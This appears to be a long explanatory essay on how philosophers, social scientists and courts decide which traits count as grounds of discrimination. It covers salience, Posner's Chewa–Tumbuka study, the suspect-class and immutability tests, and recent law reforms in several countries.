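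The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson drops the salience condition. He requires only that the discriminator respond to some perceived difference between the victim and other people, and gives the example of an employer who hires by hair colour in a society where hair colour has no social significance. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this counts too many acts as discrimination. Most murderers see some difference between their victims and other people, but we call a murder discriminatory only if it has to do with the victim's race, religion or something similar. A burglar who chooses the house with the weaker lock also distinguishes between neighbours, but that isn't what makes the burglary wrong.

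Thomsen's *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011) examines the best argument for the condition, which is that discrimination against salient groups does extra harm. The harm builds up when many people exclude the same group, and members who expect rejection may stop trying. In an invented example, a woman applies for 20 jobs and has a 10 per cent chance of an offer from each employer who considers her fairly. If all 20 do, she has an 88 per cent chance of at least one offer. If one employer refuses to hire her because of her ear lobes, her chance falls to 86 per cent. If ten refuse to hire people of her ethnicity, it falls to 65 per cent.

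Thomsen accepts that the extra harm is real but doesn't think it justifies a sharp line between salient groups and everyone else. An emotionally vulnerable person might suffer more from one strange and very public rejection than another person suffers from an ordinary racist one. To exclude the strange case from discrimination, someone would have to show that discrimination begins at a certain level of harm and that only salient groups ever reach it, and Thomsen thinks nobody has shown either.

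Lippert-Rasmussen concedes most of this. He says, in a passage that Thomsen quotes, that an employer's preference for green eyes can be as bad as real discrimination and reflect just as badly on the employer's character. But he argues that such preferences usually do little harm because few people share them. He restricts the word "discrimination" to salient groups because he thinks that is how people ordinarily use it.

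It isn't clear that people ordinarily limit the word "discrimination" to treatment based on socially important traits. Thomsen doubts that anyone would be puzzled if he complained of discrimination by a boss who disliked first names beginning with F. *What is the folk concept of discrimination?* (2024) notes that most theorists claim to be describing the ordinary concept. It tests whether that concept requires that someone else received better treatment, and whether it requires that the discriminator and the victim belong to different groups. A similar survey about ear lobes and first names would help test whether the trait must be socially important.

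Hellman (2014), in her review of *Born Free and Equal?*, raises a different objection. Lippert-Rasmussen wants to define discrimination before saying what makes it wrong. But if an employer rejects Jane for her freckles, Hellman can't see what entitles Lippert-Rasmussen to say this isn't discrimination without some view about why discrimination is wrong. A defender of the condition could supply that view. The Stanford entry does so when it argues that the idea of discrimination is worth having because it picks out injustices that follow salient categories, and these injustices have been among the most widespread and serious in history.

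The two sides agree that the ear-lobe applicant has a real complaint and that racism generally does more damage. They still disagree about whether both cases are discrimination, which affects how other cases are classified. An employer might, for example, hire nobody under 175 centimetres. On the usual view, this may be indirect discrimination against women, since far more women than men are too short. If every trait counts equally, the rule discriminates directly against short people. Thomsen admits that this makes it hard to explain indirect discrimination in the usual way. Salience does seem to explain why people worry more about the women than about short men, even if it is a poor test of whether a particular rejected applicant has been wronged.

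Some groups matter in only one setting. Holroyd describes experiments in which psychologists told people that they tended to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen, then asked them to share out rewards. People favoured their own group, even though it had existed for only a few minutes and meant nothing outside the laboratory. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition excludes these groups. Holroyd suggests that philosophers who want to include them could define salience relative to a context, so that overestimators are salient in that laboratory and nowhere else. But eye colour would then be salient in the office of an employer who hires by eye colour, and requiring salience would exclude very few groups.

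### Chewas and Tumbukas

The political scientist Daniel Posner found a place to test whether a trait becomes salient because it marks a deep cultural difference. In 1891 British administrators drew a border between what are now Zambia and Malawi, with little regard for who lived there. It cut through the lands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas, so that each now lives in both countries. Posner could therefore compare relations between them on each side of the border while holding their cultural differences constant.

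For *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), Posner chose two Chewa villages a few miles apart on opposite sides of the border, and a similar pair of Tumbuka villages. Interviewers asked roughly 40 people in each village about the other group.

They first asked how the two peoples differed, and heard much the same answers on both sides of the border. The two peoples speak different languages and have different dances. A Tumbuka father expects seven cows when his daughter marries, people said, while a Chewa father gets a chicken. But when the interviewers asked how people felt about each other, the answers depended on the country:

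| Attitude to the other group | Malawi | Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| Would not vote for one of them as president | 61% | 21% |
| Would not marry one of them | 55% | 24% |

Posner attributes the difference to the size of the groups. Chewas were about 28 per cent of Malawi's population and Tumbukas about 12 per cent, but in Zambia, a larger country, they were only about 7 and 4 per cent. A Malawian politician who wins every Chewa vote needs another 22 percentage points for a majority, so it makes sense to campaign as the Chewa candidate. A Zambian politician who does the same needs another 43, so it makes more sense to appeal to everyone from the east of the country, including Tumbukas, against larger blocs such as the Bemba-speakers of the north. Zambian Chewas and Tumbukas are therefore usually political allies, while in Malawi they have backed rival parties.

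The gaps in the table are too wide to be due to chance in who was at home to be interviewed. The study's main weakness is that it compares only two countries, which differ in more than the size of their groups. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi from independence until 1994, presented himself as a champion of Chewa culture and made Chewa the national language. That could have set Tumbukas against Chewas whatever the size of the groups. Group size may also explain Banda's policy, since a Zambian president would have gained little by favouring 7 per cent of the population, but data from four villages can't show how much of the division came from Banda and how much from group size.

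A comparison within one country removes most of these differences. Posner's later book, *Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa* (2005), compares Zambia's elections under one-party rule, from 1973 to 1991, with the multi-party elections before and after. Under one-party rule, the only real contests were for local seats, where a single tribe could be large enough to win, and tribe mattered most in how people voted. When parties competed for national power, the broader language groups mattered more. Zambians had both identities throughout, and the election rules affected which one was worth using.

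### Before elections and after football matches

If ethnicity matters because it is useful for winning power, people should think of themselves in ethnic terms more often when power is at stake. Benn Eifert, Edward Miguel and Posner tested this in *Political Competition and Ethnic Identification in Africa* (2010), using 22 surveys of more than 35,000 people in ten African countries. Interviewers asked people which group, apart from their nationality, they felt they belonged to first and foremost. People could name anything, such as their religion, job or ethnic group.

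The surveys took place at different distances from presidential elections. For each month closer to a competitive election, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to give an ethnic answer, and they became less likely to name their occupation or class. If the trend is steady, a survey taken in the month of a competitive election will find about 11 points more ethnic identification than one taken six months earlier. But everyone in a survey was about the same distance from an election, so the result depends on only 22 survey dates, and something else that happened around a few of them could distort it.

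*Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (2020), by Emilio Depetris-Chauvin, Ruben Durante and Filipe Campante, uses more precise timing. It draws on African surveys that happened to be under way when the national football team played an official match, covering more than 70 such matches between 2000 and 2015. It compares people in the same country who were interviewed just before and just after a match. The order of the interviews had nothing to do with football, so the two groups should otherwise have been much alike.

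After their national football team won, people were about 37 per cent less likely to say that they identified more with their ethnic group than with their country. Only a minority said so to begin with, so the drop amounts to a few percentage points. People also became more trusting of other ethnic groups. Countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had less violent conflict over the next six months than countries that narrowly missed out. This makes it harder to dismiss the survey answers as a passing good mood, although we can infer little from it about whom employers will hire a year later.

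### Who said what?

In *Can Race Be Erased?* (2001), Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that the human mind evolved to keep track of alliances, and that people pay attention to race where it helps to predict who sides with whom. Our distant ancestors rarely travelled far enough to meet people of another race, so the mind is unlikely to have evolved to notice race for its own sake.

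Their experiment relied on memory errors. American students saw photographs of eight young men, each paired with things he had said during an argument between two basketball teams. Each team had two Black and two white players. The students then took a surprise test in which they matched 24 statements to the men who had made them. People who sort speakers by race tend to confuse one Black man with another, even if they never mention race.

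For any statement, a student can wrongly pick any of seven men, three of the same race as the real speaker and four of the other race. If she makes 14 mistakes by guessing at random, she should pick a man of the speaker's race about six times. If she does so ten times, she has probably been sorting the men by race.

When all the men wore the same grey shirts, students confused men of the same race much more often than chance would predict. When the teams wore different colours, students confused teammates more and relied on race much less. Watching mixed teams for less than four minutes weakened a habit that most of the students had probably had since childhood. But when the researchers used teams of men and women, students still sorted people by sex almost as strongly as before.

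David Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby found the same pattern in 2014 with groups that cooperated but were not in conflict. People sorted others by race less, and in some versions the effect of race disappeared, but sorting by sex did not change. The next year, Pietraszewski and colleagues found that sorting by race also fell when support for a political party cut across race, while sorting by sex and age did not change. These are useful replications, but they come largely from the same group of researchers. All the experiments also measure whom people confuse with one another, not whom they would reject for a job.

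### Ready to mind and a good fit

An older theory in social psychology covers all these cases without any claim about evolution. Penelope Oakes set it out in *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987), a book by John Turner and several colleagues, drawing on Jerome Bruner's work on perception. She argued that people use a category when it is both accessible and a good fit. A category is accessible when it comes readily to mind, through habit, recent reminders or a person's current aims. It fits when it matches the differences people can see.

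Turner and his colleagues expressed part of fit as a ratio, the average difference between people in different categories divided by the average difference between people in the same category. Suppose four colleagues rate two proposals out of ten:

| | Sex | Age | Childcare subsidy | Better pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Woman | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Beth | Woman | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Carl | Man | 61 | 3 | 9 |
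| Dan | Man | 24 | 4 | 4 |

On childcare, the women differ from the men by 5 points on average, while the two women differ by 1 point, as do the two men. The ratio for sex is 5 ÷ 1 = 5. For age, people in different groups differ by 3 points on average and people in the same group by 5, a ratio of 0.6. Someone listening to this discussion will probably hear women disagreeing with men. On pensions, the ratio is 0.6 for sex and 5 for age, and the listener will hear the old disagreeing with the young.

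The direction of the difference matters too. If the men had wanted the childcare subsidy and the women had opposed it, the ratio would still be 5, but a listener who expected the opposite might look for another explanation. Oakes, Turner and Alexander Haslam tested this in 1991 with a staged discussion among arts and science students. Viewers were most likely to explain a speaker's opinion by their field of study when the arts students disagreed with the science students and each group held the views people expected of it.

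The theory fits Posner's villages well. In Malawi, election campaigns keep the words "Chewa" and "Tumbuka" in people's minds, and the parties correspond to the groups. In Zambia, the two peoples differ much less from each other in politics than either does from the Bemba-speakers, so the category "Easterner" fits. The theory can also explain the basketball experiment, since coloured shirts bring the teams to mind and the argument divides the men by team.

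It is less able to explain why people kept sorting by sex. Its defenders can say that sex is more accessible than race, but unless they measure accessibility separately, they could say that about any category that persists. The alliance theory predicted the difference in advance, which counts in its favour. The two theories have mostly the same practical implication, that deciding which traits matter in a given place requires finding out who sides with whom there and which differences people have been thinking about.

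### When people stop mentioning a trait

The psychologists and political scientists measured narrower things than Lippert-Rasmussen defined. Oakes's categories can gain and lose salience within a single conversation, and Posner was mainly interested in politics. In Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, a trait has to matter in many parts of life, so a country where ethnicity matters only in the month before each election would be a doubtful case. Posner's question about marriage is valuable partly because it shows that the division extends beyond voting. It also shows that the division still existed in Zambia, where about a quarter of people ruled out such a marriage.

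People can also stop talking about a trait while continuing to act on it, so how often politicians mention a trait can be a misleading measure of its importance. For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials often described their country as a racial democracy, and the military government left the question about colour out of the 1970 census. Using a 1976 household survey that asked about colour again, the sociologists Carlos Hasenbalg and Nelson do Valle Silva found that Black and mixed-race Brazilians earned less than white Brazilians, even with similar schooling. In 2018, according to the national statistics office, white workers still earned about 74 per cent more on average than Black and mixed-race workers.

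Hostility toward a group doesn't necessarily mean that the group is badly off. Many Malawians wouldn't vote for a Tumbuka, but Scottish missionaries had opened schools early in the north, where most Tumbukas live, and northerners went on to win more than their share of university places. Banda's government then introduced regional quotas that reduced those places. A researcher would have classed Tumbukas as advantaged or excluded depending on whether the study recorded only education or only attitudes.

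An inherited gap can also persist after a group stops being salient. Suppose everyone in the invented town with the reading lessons forgot overnight who belonged to which group, so that group A was no longer salient. If an employer then gave all the adults a reading test, half of A and four-fifths of B would pass, an impact ratio of 0.63. Nobody would notice the gap unless someone had kept a record of who used to belong to A.

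## What makes a trait qualify for legal protection?

Employers, landlords and neighbours all treat convicted murderers differently from other people. This makes murderers a socially salient group on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, but neither Title VII nor the Equality Act protects them. A trait therefore needs more than salience to qualify for legal protection, and judges and theorists disagree about what else it needs.

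Some tests for legal protection concern the trait that defines a group, such as whether people can change it or whether it affects how well they do a job. Others concern how people with the trait have been treated. These tests can give different results. For example, eye colour is harder to change than religion, but religious minorities have been persecuted for centuries, unlike people with green eyes.

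### A footnote about minorities

The American test grew out of *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat. The justices had recently stopped second-guessing economic laws, on the theory that voters could get rid of bad ones. Justice Harlan Stone suggested an exception in the opinion's fourth footnote. He wrote that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might keep the political process from protecting them, and that judges might then need to examine a law more closely.

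Milk dealers who dislike a law can offer their votes to farmers or bankers in return for help in repealing it, but a minority that nobody will bargain with cannot. This argument fitted Black Southerners in 1938 very well, since most of them could not vote, but it fits other groups less well. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman objected in 1985 that people who live close together and recognise one another find it fairly easy to organise. Scattered or hidden groups, such as poor people, or gay people who conceal their sexuality, may have more trouble, even though they are neither discrete nor insular.

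Courts later developed the footnote into a test for a suspect class, a group whose unequal treatment by the state they review with special strictness. Khalilzadeh (2026), in *Deconstructing Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence on Transgender Rights*, lists four factors:

- a history of purposeful discrimination against the group
- an immutable or highly visible trait
- a lack of political power
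- the trait's irrelevance to a person's ability to contribute to society

Under the history factor, the trait serves as a marker of past disadvantage, while the political power factor concerns whether the group can now protect itself. The other two factors are about the trait itself. The Supreme Court has never said how much weight each factor carries or whether a group must satisfy all four.

If a law singles out a suspect class, the government has to justify it under strict or intermediate scrutiny. Otherwise judges apply rational-basis review and uphold the law if they can think of any legitimate purpose it might reasonably serve.

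In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), an air force lieutenant challenged a rule that gave servicemen benefits for their wives automatically but made servicewomen prove that their husbands depended on them. Four justices wanted to treat sex like race, reasoning that sex is an accident of birth and, unlike intelligence or physical disability, often has nothing to do with ability. They admitted that women were not a small or powerless minority. The Court settled on intermediate scrutiny for sex three years later.

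In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat people with intellectual disabilities as a suspect class, partly because their condition is relevant to many things that states may properly regulate. But it struck down a Texas city's requirement that a group home for them get a special permit, because the requirement rested on irrational prejudice. A group can therefore win a case without being a suspect class. Legislators can also protect a group that is not a suspect class, as Congress has done for older workers and disabled people.

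### Barrett's history of hostile laws

The Supreme Court of the United States last had a good opportunity to apply the factors in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), when it upheld a Tennessee ban on puberty blockers and hormones for minors who want to change gender. Doctors there may still prescribe the same drugs to minors for other conditions, such as very early puberty. The majority held that the law sorted patients by age and medical use. It therefore didn't decide whether transgender people are a suspect class, although two federal appeals courts had already held that they are, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025).

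Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote separately to say that transgender people do not qualify. She argued that nobody can identify a transgender person at birth, that some people later return to living as their birth sex, and that the category is too varied to form a distinct group. She also worried that judges would have to supervise policy on medicine, toilets and sports teams. She added that the Court had already turned down older people, the poor and people with intellectual disabilities, and that as far as she could tell it had never accepted a new group under this test.

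Barrett then proposed to narrow the history factor. She would require a group to show a long record of discrimination by law, as Black Americans and women can. Mistreatment by private employers, landlords or hospitals would not count. She pointed out that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments, not private people, and that judges presume officials obey the Constitution. She thought a record of hostile statutes, unlike private prejudice, gives judges a reason to doubt that presumption. She added that judges are better at reading old statutes than at measuring how much private discrimination is enough to qualify a group for protection.

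She makes a good point about measurement, but her rule would miss groups that custom excluded so thoroughly that nobody needed a law. The Indian barbers, water-carriers and ferrymen who refused to serve lower castes were mostly following custom. Private and official prejudice are also less separate than she suggests, because the employers and landlords who dislike a group also elect the legislators.

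Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that transgender people have the history of legal discrimination Barrett was looking for. Beginning in 1843, cities including Chicago, Los Angeles and Cheyenne, Wyoming, made it a crime to wear the other sex's clothes in public. The federal government had also begun expelling transgender people from the armed forces. Sotomayor added that most ethnic groups are as varied as transgender people, and that not all of their members are recognisable on sight. A defender of Barrett could say that the clothing bans punished conduct and caught people who were not transgender. Barrett left the matter open because the parties had not argued it fully.

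Khalilzadeh argues against the requirement that a trait be identifiable at birth, and the counterexamples are strong. A law against adults who convert to Judaism would plainly be suspect, although nobody could have identified the converts as babies. Barrett's own list of suspect classes includes non-citizens, who can leave the class by naturalising.

Khalilzadeh's figures on people who return to living as their birth sex are less persuasive, because they come from a large American survey that covered only people who identified as transgender when they answered it. Among respondents who had returned to living as their birth sex, 82.5 per cent gave an outside reason, such as pressure from parents or trouble finding work, and only 2.4 per cent gave doubt about their gender. The survey missed anyone who had stopped identifying as transgender for good, and those people are the most likely to have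 had doubts.

The Court avoided the question again in June 2026, when it upheld West Virginia and Idaho laws that keep transgender girls off girls' sports teams. According to the Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026), the majority saw the laws as sorting athletes by biological sex, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that safety and fair competition justified them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, said that a school would be classifying by gender identity if it had a mixed team and excluded every transgender student, but he did not say what test would apply.

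Thomas repeated his view that transgender people are not a suspect class, while Sotomayor repeated hers that they are at least a quasi-suspect class, which would require intermediate scrutiny. Across the two cases, Thomas, Barrett and Justice Samuel Alito have rejected such status, while Sotomayor and Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson have supported it. The other three justices have not taken a position. Until they do, the legal test for excluding transgender students from a mixed team may depend on which appeals court covers the school.

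### Off-reserve voters in Canada

Canada's constitution lists grounds of discrimination, including race, religion, sex, age and disability, and lets judges add analogous grounds, meaning traits that resemble the listed ones. When the Supreme Court added citizenship in 1989, Justice Bertha Wilson borrowed the American phrase "discrete and insular minorities" and noted that non-citizens had little political power.

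Ten years later the Court gave much more weight to the trait itself. *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999) concerned the Batchewana, an Indigenous band in Ontario whose members mostly lived off its reserves. Federal law let only residents of the reserve vote in band elections. A majority said that an analogous ground is a trait that people either cannot change or can change "only at unacceptable cost to personal identity". They called the second kind constructively immutable and gave religion as an example.

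The judges accepted off-reserve residence as an analogous ground for band members, without making residence a ground for everybody else. They thought that living on or off the reserve meant much more to band members than moving to another town means to an ordinary Canadian. Many band members also had little choice about where they lived, because reserves were short of land and housing.

Eisen (2013), in *Grounding Equality in Social Relationships*, regrets that the Court moved from looking at a group's disadvantage and circumstances to examining traits in the abstract. The Court recognised no new protected ground in the fourteen years after *Corbiere*. In 2011 it considered whether Ontario could give farm workers weaker labour rights than other employees, but decided the case without saying whether they were a protected group. Farm workers would probably fail a test of constructive immutability,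 since people can leave farm work, but their low pay and lack of bargaining power would have helped them under the older approach. Eisen suspects that Canadian judges may share what the American scholar Kenji Yoshino calls "pluralism anxiety", the fear that one group after another will ask for protection.

### What counts as "other status" in Europe?

The European Court of Human Rights admits new grounds more readily, then varies how strictly it reviews them. It has usually taken "other status" in Article 14 to mean a personal characteristic, innate or not, that distinguishes people or groups. In *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010), a man serving a long prison sentence complained that he needed a minister's approval for parole when prisoners serving shorter sentences or life sentences did not. The British government argued that the length of a sentence was not a status, but the Court disagreed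 and he won. In 1999, a Turkish prisoner had lost a case that seems little different, because the Court thought the parole rule there distinguished between kinds of offence, not kinds of people.

After a court accepts a trait as a protected ground, whether people chose it affects how strongly the government must justify treating them differently. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss *Bah v. United Kingdom* (2011), in which a council refused a homeless mother priority for housing because of her son's immigration status. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against her. It accepted immigration status as a ground but required less justification than it would for nationality, because most people choose whether to migrate.

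A group's past disadvantage can make the review stricter. In *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011), the authorities had refused a residence permit to a man with HIV who was married to a Russian. The Court demanded especially good reasons because people with HIV had long suffered prejudice, and it ruled in his favour. European judges therefore use the trait mainly to decide whether they can hear a complaint, while past disadvantage helps them decide how strong a justification the state must give. This seems sensible, because a prisoner with an unusual complaint can get a hearing without having to show that long-term prisoners resemble a persecuted minority.

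### The trouble with immutability

American, Canadian and European judges all give some weight to whether people can change a trait, understandably, since a penalty seems crueller when its victims can do nothing to avoid it. But immutability is a poor test for protected traits, because the law protects some traits that people can change and leaves out others that they can't. In *Against Immutability* (2015), a leading attack on the idea, the legal scholar Jessica Clarke points out that employers may reject people for low intelligence, which some think innate, but not for their religion, which they could change. Foran adds the examples of hair colour and height, which are largely fixed but not covered by any general ban.

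American judges tried to fix the immutability test in much the same way as the Canadians. In a 1989 case about a gay soldier, Judge William Norris argued that a trait is immutable if it is so central to identity that the government should not penalise anyone for refusing to change it. In an earlier opinion in the same case, he had said that racial discrimination would not become constitutional if doctors invented a cheap and painless way of changing skin colour. The example is persuasive, but it shows that whether a trait can be physically changed was never the reason for protecting it.

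Clarke objects that the repaired test, which asks whether people should have to change a trait, protects choices that judges already consider respectable. Foran thinks the test is circular, since its question is nearly the same as asking whether the law should protect the trait. Identity alone is no better as a test. Some people care more about their football club than their race. If judges go by what each person cares about, they must protect those people's support for their club, and perhaps not the race of someone who is indifferent to it. If judges decide for everyone which identities are fundamental, Clarke's objection applies again.

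Some parts of religion are also easier to change than others. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that courts protect holding a belief almost absolutely, but weigh expressing it, such as by wearing a headscarf at work, against other interests. A test that classifies whole traits as either fixed or chosen can't capture such differences.

### Khaitan and Foran on what a ground needs

Khaitan's theory has two main conditions for a protected ground. First, the trait must divide people into groups, at least one of which is significantly more likely than another to suffer lasting, wide-ranging and substantial disadvantage. Khaitan thinks the law exists to reduce this disadvantage, which only has to correlate with the trait, whether or not anyone caused it. Second, success in life should not depend on the trait, either because people can't effectively change it or because it reflects a fundamental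 choice, such as a religion. Sex qualifies because women fare worse than men, and once it qualifies, the law can protect men as well.

This makes disadvantage central to the test. Foran's test focuses instead on attitudes, requiring that the trait be morally irrelevant and that people who have it be widely viewed as unequal. People may hold such attitudes without realising it, like an employer who avoids hiring young women in case they take maternity leave. Some people also despise redheads, but Foran thinks too few do to justify legal protection.

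Moral irrelevance explains why murderers get no protection. People who look down on them are responding to something they did, whereas being Black or a woman does not reflect badly on anyone. A morally irrelevant trait can still make a practical difference. If a shop's customers are racist, hiring a Black assistant may cost the owner money, but an owner who refuses for that reason puts profit above the applicant's dignity. But an airline that refuses to hire a blind pilot does not treat him as an inferior. Foran uses this difference to explain why disability law allows wider exceptions than race law.

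One of Foran's two examples against requiring group disadvantage is intelligence. People of below-average intelligence, even those who are not disabled, tend to have lower incomes and shorter lives, so they seem to meet Khaitan's first condition, yet nobody expects universities to stop using entrance exams. Khaitan can fairly answer that disadvantage is only one of his conditions and that ability may properly affect who gets a place. Foran's own reason for excluding intelligence is weaker. He sees little evidence that people look down on the less intelligent, but "moron" was once a clinical term and is now an insult.

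Foran's other example is an imaginary Northern Ireland where Catholics and Protestants are as hostile to each other as they were at the height of the Troubles, but are equally successful and equally likely to suffer discrimination. Khaitan's theory seems to leave religion unprotected there, which few people would accept. A defender could reply that both groups are worse off than people of other faiths or none, whom nobody attacks, and that this gap is enough for religion to qualify. But if everyone in the country were Catholic or Protestant, there would be no such gap, and Foran's objection would succeed.

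### Ears without lobes

All these tests start from a trait. Popescu-Sarry (2023), in *Discrimination Without Traits*, doubts that this is the right place to start. Some philosophers use ear lobes as an example of a trait that could never matter, and she answers them with the case of the Cagots, a despised minority in early modern France and Spain. Their neighbours made them live in separate settlements, barred them from many trades and public fountains, and made them use a separate church door. One doctor who examined them reported that their ears had no lobes. In some places the authorities also made them wear a badge, which suggests that their ears did not really identify them.

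Popescu-Sarry concludes that people often invent or exaggerate a difference to justify a hierarchy they have already built. She therefore defines a ground of discrimination as a social position (a place in society with its own expectations, rules and chances in life) and treats the trait only as a marker of who occupies it.

Her approach works well for people who suffer because of a trait they don't have. In *Coleman v. Attridge Law* (2008), the EU's highest court held that the ban on disability discrimination can protect an employee whose boss treats her badly because she cares for her disabled child. The mother isn't disabled, but she shares much of the position that disability creates. The approach also covers darker-skinned members of a minority whom lighter-skinned members look down on, although a race column in a dataset puts them all in one group.

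But positions are much harder to prove than traits. A claimant would have to show how attitudes, institutions and opportunities combine to disadvantage people like her, and honest judges could easily disagree about whether they do. Popescu-Sarry does not want the law to stop using traits, and a statute would be hard to write without them. Her account may be more useful for deciding which traits to list, and how broadly to interpret them, than for replacing the list.

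### Body weight and poverty

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that Europeans are still debating legal protection for groups such as obese people and people with low incomes. The table compares the traits on three of the tests.

| Test | Body weight | Poverty |
|---|---|---|
| US suspect class | Probably fails | Fails |
| Canada's constructive immutability | Uncertain | Courts have disagreed |
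| Foran's two conditions | Probably passes | Passes, with wide exceptions |

Weight is highly visible, but the other American factors count against it. About 40 per cent of American adults are obese, so they are not a small minority. Few laws have singled them out, which would defeat their claim under Barrett's version of the history factor. Weight also matters in some jobs, such as firefighting. A state can still protect obese people by statute, as Michigan has since 1976.

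In Canada, whether weight qualifies for protection would depend on how hard it is to lose. A 2001 analysis of 29 American studies found that after five years dieters had regained more than three-quarters of the weight they had lost, which suggests that weight is close to immutable. Newer drugs such as semaglutide work better, although people in one trial regained about two-thirds of the loss within a year of stopping. If the drugs become cheap and their effects last, weight will fail a strict test of immutability, and employers who despise fat people will be in a better legal position. This resembles Judge Norris's example of skin colour and is a good reason not to rely on the test.

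Foran doesn't say whether weight should qualify, but it seems to meet his conditions. Many people take a heavy body as a sign of laziness or weak character, which is the kind of attitude he has in mind. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2019) found that Americans' unconscious bias by race and sexual orientation fell between 2007 and 2016, while their bias against fat people rose slightly. EU law has a closed list of protected traits that doesn't include weight, so a heavy worker has to show that he is disabled. In the 2014 case of a Danish childminder who weighed about 160 kilograms, the EU's highest court said that obesity can be a disability if it hinders someone's working life over the long term.

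In 1973, the US Supreme Court declined to treat poverty as a protected trait in a case about school funding. Demetrio Rodriguez and other parents in a poor, mostly Mexican American part of San Antonio had complained that Texas paid for schools largely out of local property taxes. Their district spent $356 a year on each pupil, while a rich one nearby spent $594. The Court called the group allegedly discriminated against "large, diverse, and amorphous", because poor families did not necessarily live in the districts with the least taxable property. This was a sound objection to using districts as a measure of poverty, but it is a weaker reason to reject a claim by people whom a law excludes for being poor, because a court could check their incomes.

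Canadian appeal courts have disagreed about whether economic disadvantage qualifies. Ontario's court accepted the receipt of social assistance as an analogous ground in 2002, but Nova Scotia's rejected poverty in a 2009 case about electricity prices because people can move in and out of it. That is true of many adults over a lifetime, but children cannot control their parents' income.

Poverty meets some of Foran's conditions, since it reflects badly on nobody and plenty of people look down on the poor, but ability to pay is relevant to nearly every sale. A landlord who turns down a tenant because she earns less than the rent isn't treating her as an inferior, but he may well be if he turns her down because she would pay with state benefits that cover the rent. A law could allow the first refusal and forbid the second. Popescu-Sarry draws a similar line. She would look beyond people's pay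 and consider whether others suspect them of being stupid or immoral, whether their accents and clothes keep them out of good jobs, and whether the stigma lasts after their income rises.

Khaitan's first condition is that one group be worse off than another. With race, someone has to find out whether this is true, but poverty always meets the condition because the poor are worse off by definition. Whether poverty qualifies for protection therefore depends entirely on whether people can effectively change it.

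British equality law does not list poverty as a protected characteristic, so poor claimants have had to rely on the traits it does list. In 2020 a county court in York held that a letting agent's refusal to consider tenants on housing benefit was indirect discrimination, because it disadvantaged women and disabled people. A man without a disability could not have used that argument against the same agent. For tenants in England, the Renters' Rights Act 2025 has since addressed the problem by forbidding landlords to turn people away for receiving benefits, without changing the Equality Act's list.

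## Why does the list of protected groups change?

Britain banned race discrimination in public places in 1965, sex discrimination in 1975, disability discrimination in 1995 and age discrimination at work in 2006. Employers turned away people in their fifties throughout those years, and age was as hard to change in 1965 as it is now. The tests that judges and theorists apply to a trait therefore can't explain why protection for older workers came 41 years after the first ban. The timing depends on who can change a list, such as legislators, judges and city councillors, and on what pushes them to act.

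### Votes in Malta, Guernsey and Western Australia

On 22 July 2026 Malta's parliament voted 72–0 to add disability to the protected characteristics in the constitution, as The Malta Independent's *Bill guaranteeing constitutional protection for persons with disabilities passes unanimously* (2026) reports. The minister for inclusion, Julia Farrugia, said statutes and treaties already guaranteed disabled people's rights, so the amendment created no new ones. But disabled people can now bring a claim under the constitution. Farrugia compared the vote to a 2014 amendment for LGBTIQ+ people.

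Just before that vote, MPs had considered a bill to set up a human rights and equality commission. The opposition walked out because it wanted a public consultation first, and the remaining MPs voted 38–0 in favour, short of the two-thirds majority the bill needed. Opposition MPs then returned to vote for the disability amendment. Both parties could support adding another ground to the constitution but could not agree on the commission.

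Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, is adding grounds in stages. Since October 2023, its main discrimination law has covered race, disability, carer status, sexual orientation, and religion or belief. Before the 2025 election, the island's parliament approved plans to ban age discrimination, but officials expect to finish drafting the law only in 2027 and bring it into force in 2028, according to Guernsey Press' *Age discrimination law due to be in place by 2028* (2026). The delay is mainly because other bills are ahead of it in the drafting queue. Sex discrimination is illegal only at work, and extending the ban to shops, schools and housing will need another debate.

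The Western Australian government's Equal Opportunity Bill would overhaul an entire 1984 law and protect, among others, people who are homeless or exposed to domestic violence, as Carolino (2026) explains in *WA's new anti-discrimination laws remove exemptions for judges, MPs*. The bill draws on a law reform commission's 2022 review and would also make judges, MPs and local councillors follow the same rules as other employers. MPs began debating it in November 2026, and the opposition raised concerns about its definitions of sex, according to Watson's *Debate on the Equal Opportunity reforms is underway* (2026).

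### What judges can add

A court can add a ground to an open-ended list without waiting for legislators. In 1996 a Lisbon court took custody of a girl away from her father, João Salgueiro da Silva Mouta, partly because he lived with another man. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, holding that Article 14 of the European Convention covers sexual orientation. In a 2003 case against Austria, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite, the Court said that a majority's bias against gay people could no more justify a law than hostility to people of another race could.

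Courts can occasionally add to a closed list too. A college in Alberta, Canada, dismissed Delwin Vriend in 1991 because he was gay. The province's human rights statute did not list sexual orientation, and its politicians had repeatedly refused to add it. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the omission violated the constitution's guarantee of equality and ordered that the statute apply as if it listed sexual orientation.

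American judges have no such power over Title VII, but they decide what its five grounds mean. Gerald Bostock lost his job with Clayton County, Georgia, after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which also covered the cases of a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender funeral director, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination.

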